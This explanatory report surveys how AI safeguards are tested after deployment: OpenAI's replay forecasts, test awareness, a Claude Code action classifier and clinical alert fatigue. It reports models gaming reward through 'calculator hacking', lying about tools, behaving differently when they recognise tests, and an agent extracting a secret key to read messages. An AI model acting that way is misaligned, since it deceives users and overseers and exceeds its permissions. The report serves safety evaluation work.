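In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges than in the long conversations that come with heavy use, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then give an answer that broke its own rules many messages later. OpenAI also said that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

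A test made of single questions can't reveal that a safeguard works less well in long conversations, and a test with only a few long conversations can easily miss it. Suppose a safeguard works 99% of the time in short conversations and 90% in very long ones. If 1% of the test conversations are very long, the overall score is 98.9%, and few testers would notice the difference from 99%. But very long conversations may make up much more than 1% of the dangerous ones, since a person in a crisis may keep talking for hours.

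OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced parental controls and a plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The Decoder reported that the October 2025 GPT-5 update raised the share of acceptable answers about suicide from 77% to 91% in OpenAI's tests, and reliability in longer, harder conversations to over 95%.

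In 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries, which are notes about earlier warning signs that help the model recognise risks that emerge only over time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI measured a 52% improvement in safe responses where a user might harm others and a 39% improvement in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations, so some contained errors. These errors could mislead the model in later answers, and a test of single conversations would miss that.

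### Unusual searches in Google's AI Overviews

A longer trial helps only if it includes the kinds of cases that come up later. Google released AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States in May 2024, after a trial version had been out for a year (9to5Google, 2024). Google had also used red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and had tried the feature on samples of typical queries and a portion of live searches.

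Within about two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. When asked how many rocks a person should eat, the feature drew on a satirical article that a geology software company had republished on its website. Another answer suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, an idea from a discussion forum. Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of the episode, points out that many other screenshots were fake and that practically nobody had searched for the rocks question before.

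Samples of typical queries will nearly always miss a question like that. The publicity then changed the mix of queries further, because people began typing nonsense that seemed designed to produce more mistakes. Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, limits on using satire and forum posts as sources, and showing the summaries less often where they weren't helping.

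Google found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that showed an AI Overview. This low rate covers harmful or obscene material, so it might not include silly answers. It also counts each query once, however many people typed it, so a wrong answer to a suddenly popular question can reach a large audience without noticeably changing the rate.

### Three checks and what they miss

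A company can start by sorting a random sample of recent conversations by language, age group, topic, length and how long the user has been a customer, then comparing each category's share with its share in the pilot. Staff don't have to judge which conversations were dangerous, so the check is quick enough to run every week. It won't show that a familiar phrase has changed its meaning, and it can't count a group that the categories leave out. OpenAI's published figures on language, for example, exclude users under 18. A team checking a self-harm filter would need to know about teenagers, even though leaving them out makes sense for a public report.

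A group's share of all traffic can also be a misleading guide to its share of dangerous conversations. Suppose the unfamiliar group makes up 20% of conversations, and its conversations are three times as likely to be dangerous as everyone else's. The group then accounts for 43% of the dangerous ones. The improved filter's overall sensitivity is therefore 80%, not the 88% you would get by weighting the group at 20%.

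The company therefore has to measure sensitivity in each group separately, using dangerous cases found without using the filter. Even with 100 such cases in a group, a measured sensitivity of 60% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and if one conversation in 2,000 is dangerous, staff would have to read about 200,000 random conversations to find that many. They can save time by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the filter's cutoff, provided they correct for the uneven sampling. They must also read some with low scores, because otherwise they will never find the dangerous conversations that the filter scores as entirely safe.

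Even a large check can miss relevant patients, as the sepsis study shows. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so the count missed patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, who may have most needed an alert. The study also excluded patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, that was 30% of the visits with sepsis.

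The choice of groups to compare also matters. The researchers compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that the model's performance varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group. They did not separate emergency patients from those on the wards or in intensive care, although they suspected that the model worked less well for patients who fell ill in hospital. The chatbot company could similarly miss differences related to conversation length if it checks only languages and ages.

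Another check is to hold back recent cases while tuning the filter. The engineers might tune it on conversations from January to May and test it on June's. A random split of all six months would put the same slang, news stories and users in both sets and make the filter look better than it will be in July. Splitting by date shows roughly how much worse the filter gets after a month of change, but not how it will do when the product opens in a new country. If the engineers keep adjusting the filter until it does well on June's conversations, they need a newer month to test it on.

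Another problem with recent cases is that the safeguard has already influenced them. A sepsis alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders then help classify the patient as a sepsis case, so the alert seems correct partly because it went off. The researchers checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version, and found no significant difference. In the chatbot, a crisis message might lead a user to stop writing or choose other words, so the rest of the conversation no longer shows what would have happened without the message.

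All of these checks go out of date because the mix of users and cases keeps changing, even within a single deployment. The company should repeat them on a schedule and whenever it adds a country, a language, a type of input or a new model. A monthly check would have been too slow for AI Overviews, whose embarrassing answers spread within two weeks of launch. But frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the company tests 20 groups every month and investigates any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it can expect one false alarm a month even if nothing has changed. It can wait for a second month's data before retuning the filter, but if the drop is real, people in danger go unnoticed for another month.

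## Replaying real conversations to predict failure rates before release

A company that already has many users can test its next model on their recent conversations. The new model writes the replies, and the company counts the bad ones. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Its own researchers compared the predictions with what happened after release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They found that the method usually predicts the direction of large changes correctly, but that some of its predicted rates are far off.

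### The procedure

Suppose model Y is in use and the company wants to release model X, the candidate.

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of X's replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
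4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions for the grader, a language model that labels each reply. The share of replies that the grader labels as, say, harassment is the forecast for harassment.
5. After release, run the same grader on X's real conversations and compare the rates.

If the company rewrote the grader's instructions after release, a change in the measured rate might come from the new wording. Keeping the instructions fixed prevents this but doesn't make the grader accurate. A grader that misses half of all harassment will halve both the forecast and the observed rate, so the two will still match.

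Each replay tests a single reply from the new model. The earlier replies in the conversation came from the deployed model, so the test misses any tendency of the new model to steer people in a different direction over several turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. The sample does include long conversations, in proportion to their number of messages, so the test may detect a safeguard that weakens late in a conversation.

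### The test on four ChatGPT models

The researchers used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all "Thinking" (reasoning) versions. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

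The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts could not have been fitted to them.

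OpenAI's older test uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison between this test and the simulation covers nine kinds of harmful content across three changes of model, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no direction. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, both little better than chance.

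The forecast rates were also fairly close to the observed rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. On the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

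### Losing to the assumption that nothing changes

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this simple assumption, and it didn't. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Five of the categories show why:

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
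|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools very accurately, while the old rate would have been a poor guide. It compared worst with the old rate on fabricated facts, and without that category it would have been more accurate than the old rates on average. The registered analysis did show the simulation ahead on average, though not significantly, but only because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The researchers found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and corrected it, which put their own method behind.

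The simulation came closer to the real rate than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is encouraging, since large changes matter most, but a company doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. It can only see where the forecast differs from the old rate. Four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed by more than a factor of three, and in three of those the real rate moved in the predicted direction. I'd treat such a difference as a reason to read the replies behind it, but I wouldn't rely on the predicted rate itself.

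### The largest miss

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. In a December 2025 account quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In 10 million replies, that is 3,520 cases instead of 170. The simulation also predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2. A company that relied on the simulation might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

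Williams and colleagues split such errors in two by running an extra simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own users:

forecast ÷ real rate = (GPT-5.4 on old conversations ÷ GPT-5.4 on new conversations) × (GPT-5.4 on new conversations ÷ real rate)

The first ratio compares different conversations under the same model and test conditions, so it measures the change in case mix. In the second, the conversations come from the same period and only the conditions differ, so it measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces the product. If the change in case mix doubles a forecast and the test conditions halve it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

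If the replay had matched live conditions perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, mismatched conditions must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed.

Williams and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the case mix mattered so little. But the two sets of conversations were only weeks apart, the researchers had filtered both the same way, and GPT-5.4 was doing much the same job as GPT-5.2. A pilot and a mass release differ far more than that. The researchers also warn against reading the result as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

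### Rates that move while the model stays the same

Misbehaviour rates also changed from week to week while a single model was in use. For the typical category, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the categories that varied most. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI updating ChatGPT's standing instructions while a model is in use.

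A single "before" figure is unreliable because failure rates can change even when the model doesn't. If harassment doubles in the week after a release, the new model may be responsible, or the rate may have been about to rise anyway. Replaying the same conversations through both models separates these explanations because it keeps the users and the week the same. The researchers drew their conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. OpenAI similarly warned that its forecasts for GPT-5.5 reflect one point in time and can go out of date as traffic and internal processing change.

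### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the results will mislead its testers. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

To measure the problem, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They also searched its written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and for any thoughts about grading or oversight. The June version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives these rates:

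| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

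GPT-5.2 often judged whether a conversation was a test from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Test awareness has not followed a steady trend in later models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found remarks about alignment tests in 16% of its samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks before releasing the next-generation Astra, 9.6% of Astra's runs showed signs of test awareness, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. Models may therefore recognize a replay as a test even when it uses real conversations.

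*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* argues that a model with bad aims wouldn't need to recognise tests. It could behave well by default and act on those aims only when confident that the situation was real. A replay that merely left the model unsure would then show nothing wrong.

### Simulating tools

The work of an agent that edits files, runs programs and sends network requests is harder to replay than a chat. One task can involve hundreds of such steps, and the files and services have usually changed since the original run. Running an untested model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

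OpenAI's researchers used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex, and asked a judge model to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated runs. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

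OpenAI has since used these simulations in its release reviews. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* recounts that, before GPT-5.6 came out, they helped show that it overstepped users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages. The judge picked Astra's simulated runs as real 42.6% of the time, so they were somewhat easier to identify as simulated than those in the earlier experiment. OpenAI cautions that the results reflect use by its own staff more than use by customers.

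### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public dataset of volunteers' chats. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecast was right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category.

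Replaying WildChat conversations gave decent predictions, given that the conversations were two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that replaying them even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. But the prediction errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and multi-step work were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contain little of the work in which those failures arise.

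Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Rare failures and new users

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would still happen almost 50 times a day.

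An unknown kind of misbehaviour has to be more common before an audit can detect it. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind, and the researchers conclude that none occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies. That figure assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. The evidence for the second assumption is thin. The audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it.

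Old conversations also contain few or no requests that depend on a new ability. If the next model can control a user's computer and the current one can't, hardly anyone will have asked for that yet. Sampling more of the same conversations doesn't help, which is one reason OpenAI keeps using red-teaming and other targeted tests alongside the simulation.

Replaying the invented chatbot's pilot conversations would show only how a new model responds to those 1,000 users. The method becomes much more useful once the product is large, because the company can then test each new model or filter on conversations from the larger user base.

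### Nubank's simulated customers

The Brazilian bank Nubank simulates the customers as well. In *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), language models play customers with a problem such as a missing bank card and respond to whatever the bank's support agent writes. This lets the bank test whole conversations, whereas OpenAI's replay stops after one reply. Simulated tools return made-up account data, so the tests never access real accounts, but they also miss faults in the bank's own systems.

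The researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of the agent. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. Its failure scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones, but with only four versions, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The simulated customers also wrote far more than real customers, typically 111 words per conversation compared with 19.

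Nubank uses the simulation to choose which versions to try with real customers, which requires less accuracy than forecasting a failure rate. It screened 29 configurations of a successor agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations. The model it chose failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of its simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use, so engineers worked on that weakness before the live trial. In the trial, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. This shows that the chosen model was good, but not whether the simulation rejected a better one, because the rejected models never reached customers.

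## Setting alert thresholds that people will still act on

Replaying real conversations also helps a company estimate how common dangerous cases are, which it needs to know when deciding how readily a safeguard should raise an alert. Many filters score each case and flag every case above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones. Engineers often choose the threshold using a test set in which dangerous cases are far more common than in real use, so the staff who read the alerts will see a larger share of false alarms than the engineers saw in testing.

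### From error rates to alert precision

Suppose a safeguard checks N cases, and a share p of them are dangerous. With sensitivity s and false positive rate f, it flags s × p × N dangerous cases and f × (1 − p) × N harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the alert precision, and N cancels out:

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

An alert with a sensitivity of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4% has a precision of 0.083 / (0.083 + 0.0036), or about 96%, in a test set where 10% of cases are dangerous. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, its precision falls to 0.000083 / (0.000083 + 0.0039996), or about 2%.

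| Prevalence | Alert precision | False alarms for each real alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 48 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 482 |

Because N cancels, more use lowers precision only if it also changes the prevalence or the filter's error rates.

When one case in 10,000 is dangerous, improving the filter's sensitivity barely raises precision, the share of alerts that are real. Catching every dangerous case would raise precision only from 2.0% to 2.4%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 4%. For half the alerts to be real, the filter could flag only about one in 12,000 harmless cases.

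Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) argues that break-ins are so rare among the ordinary events in computer records that the false alarm rate, rather than the share of attacks caught, limits how useful an automated detector can be. These false alarms are one reason security teams leave some alerts unread.

### A second stage that removes false alarms

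The figures of 83% and 0.4% come from a real safeguard for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, the agent asks the user to approve these actions, and people who get many requests stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes replacing the user's approval with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action.

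Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. For other actions, the model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and it is instructed to block if in doubt. If this first stage flags an action, the model reviews the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage runs only on flagged actions, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage let through.

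| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 invented data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose that 100 of every million checked actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 85,000 harmless actions and miss about seven dangerous ones. Both stages together would block 4,000 harmless actions and miss 17 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage therefore removes about 81,000 false alarms but misses ten more dangerous actions. It also raises precision, the share of blocked actions that are dangerous, from 0.1% to 2%.

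The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. About nine actions were missed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 missed actions, so it is presumably an average over several runs. The second stage missed about five more actions than the first, so the true increase in the miss rate could be about 3 to 21 percentage points. The figure for invented leaks is more precise, at roughly 4% to 7%, but it comes from tests of attempts to send data out, whereas the real cases involved an agent overstepping while it tried to help.

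The real cases are also hard to collect, because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice. Anthropic took its cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is above 17%.

Uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects precision. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, precision is 2.2% with a miss rate of 8% and 1.7% with a miss rate of 30%. But almost four times as many dangerous actions would get through at the higher miss rate.

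In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it would treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

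A precision of 2% is tolerable here because a false alarm causes little disruption. The agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. The system involves a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. If false alarms were independent, a task with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one. Sending every false alarm to the user would bring back much of the interruption that auto mode is meant to remove.

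### Counting only the alerts that people act on

Low precision can be acceptable even when a person has to read every alert. If reading an alert costs $3 and catching a real danger is worth $3,000, an alert is worth reading whenever it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. Most people would value reaching someone who is about to hurt themselves at far more than $3,000.

This calculation assumes that people treat the thousandth flag as carefully as the first. If they don't, the useful measure is the share of dangerous cases that someone acts on, which is sensitivity multiplied by the share of real alerts that get the right response.

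In the invented chatbot's pilot, the filter catches 80% of dangerous conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. If staff respond correctly to 90% of the dangerous conversations it flags, they act on 72% of all dangerous conversations. Suppose the company lowers the threshold, and the filter then catches 95% of dangerous conversations but flags 5% of harmless ones. Precision drops from about 4% to 1%, and staff have almost five times as many flags to read. The change helps only if they still respond correctly to at least 76% of the dangerous conversations flagged. If that share falls to 60%, they act on only 57% of all dangerous conversations, down from 72%.

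So the company needs to know how people's responses change as they get more alerts. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software has warned doctors about risky orders for decades.

### How often doctors dismiss alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an unsuitable dose, but the doctor can usually override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drug combinations and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies covering more kinds of alert and found a similar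 range, from 46.2% to 96.2%.

Some hospitals are at the top of that range. HarmoniMD, a hospital software company, cites a 2025 analysis of one academic medical centre, which had 196,225 alerts in 2023. Staff overrode 93.5% of all alerts and 98.9% of allergy alerts. That is about 540 alerts a day, and about 35 of them changed what someone did.

Override rates alone don't show whether more alerts cause more overrides. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for such a link in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York health centres. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

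Researchers have tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which people receive more information than they have time to sort and miss useful alerts among the useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to an alert as it repeats. Cutting useless alerts may reduce overload, and changing how old alerts look may reduce desensitisation.

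The results fit the overload explanation better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no clear difference.

If each extra reminder per visit cuts the acceptance rate by 30%, adding reminders can eventually reduce the number that clinicians accept. Going from two reminders a visit to three would raise the number accepted by 5%, because three reminders at 70% of the old rate produce as many acceptances as 2.1 at the old rate. Going from three to four would lower the number accepted by 7%. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders a visit.

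That calculation assumes that adding reminders caused the difference between clinicians, which the study can't establish. Clinicians with more reminders may have had more complicated patients, although the researchers adjusted for the number of illnesses. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted reminders more often, which doesn't fit the overload explanation well. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients was responsible for this result.

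### Whether responses fall over time

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Of the six new reminders they followed, only the one for flu vaccination had acceptance that peaked early and then declined. They think this was because patients who came later in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. But they cite an earlier study of alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

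*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* followed 44 doctors at a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, through 2023. The software flagged only 2.3% of prescriptions, and doctors at first accepted 72% of the flags. Acceptance fell to 51% within the year and then levelled off, even as the number of prescriptions rose. A pilot that ended after the first few weeks would have overstated the long-term acceptance rate.

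By contrast, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024, while the number of alerts rose from 232 to 612 a year. The alerts appeared only for patients who are genetically slow to break down certain common painkillers, so most doctors would have seen them rarely.

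In that study, doctors accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% when the patient hadn't, the second figure being calculated from the published counts. A doctor whose patient has already tolerated a drug has some reason to doubt the warning. Doctors may therefore have kept responding at a steady rate more because the alerts were narrowly targeted than because the doctors resisted fatigue.

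Few studies follow alerts for long enough to show which pattern is typical. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele et al., 2025) covers 67 papers on how hospital staff use software that advises on care. Of the 70 measurements in these papers, 33 came from the first six months after the software was introduced and only ten from five or more years after. The few papers that measured use at several points did so because they combined different research methods, not to track change. The review excluded another 196 papers because they didn't say how long the software had been in use.

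Newton and colleagues also found that the papers that looked beyond two years did not mention user feedback or other parts of the rollout process. They conclude that hospitals rarely keep up such monitoring for long. A safeguard's owner can therefore learn a lot from other organisations about the first months, but may have only their own measurements to go on by the fifth year.

### Why overrides don't prove fatigue

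A high override rate could mean that doctors are too tired to heed good warnings, or that they are correctly rejecting irrelevant ones. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers compared 382 alerts with the patients' records and found that only 28, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The researchers had deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all the hospital's alerts was probably higher. But if a hospital's alerts were all like these, a doctor who judged every one correctly would override about 93% of them, almost exactly the rate in the count of 196,225 alerts.

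Override rates can also hide large differences in danger. One study in the 2020 review found that doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. By that standard, doctors wrongly dismissed about six of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts.

It is hard to judge whether an override is appropriate. Reviewers within the same study usually agreed with one another, but each research team drew up its own criteria. For drug combinations, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies in the 2020 review. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similarly wide range, with 3.2% to over 90% of overrides judged inappropriate. Some of that spread must reflect different alerts and patients, but some may reflect different standards.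 The reasons doctors select don't show whether an override was appropriate either. A doctor may choose "will monitor", a common reason, after careful thought or because it is the quickest way to close the window.

In this report, alert fatigue means a lasting fall in people's response to alerts that deserve one, caused by exposure to many alerts. Most researchers who write about it don't define it in a measurable way. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review counted alerts, which measures a suspected cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

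Wrongful overrides need different remedies depending on their cause. Ray and colleagues reason that if fatigue were the main cause, doctors would override all kinds of alert at similar rates, and the kind that is most often relevant would have the most wrongful overrides. If doctors wrongly dismiss one kind but treat others sensibly, they may be underestimating that danger. Showing fewer of those alerts might then help less than explaining the danger better, and could leave out cases that matter.

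They propose to measure fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated this measure. It would also be hard to apply to an old system, because staff who join a hospital that already shows them hundreds of alerts a week have no baseline from a time with fewer alerts.

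Asking people whether they feel fatigued by alerts could mislead too. In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some clinicians said poor alerts didn't tire them because they no longer relied on the alerts. A survey of such clinicians would record low fatigue even though the alerts had become useless.

Alert fatigue is still a real problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies on alerts from monitors worn by patients. Thirty reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient getting worse, and in some cases switched them off because nurses had been unable to keep up with them before. Switching alarms off is stronger evidence of harm than a high override rate, because the nurse can no longer judge whether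 the next alarm is real.

Alerts that people mostly dismiss may still prevent harm. Pharmaceutical Press describes a US analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that set off an alert. The alerts probably prevented 402 harmful drug effects, 49 of them potentially serious. That is about one prevented harm for every 700 alerted prescriptions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time and attention the other 699 take.

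Controlled studies of alerts show mixed benefits. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, but in only eight of the 13 randomised trials. Few studies measured whether patients did better, and most fell short on basic quality criteria. For warnings about drug combinations, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found only eight controlled studies from 1990 to 2024.

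### Alerts that pass one at a time

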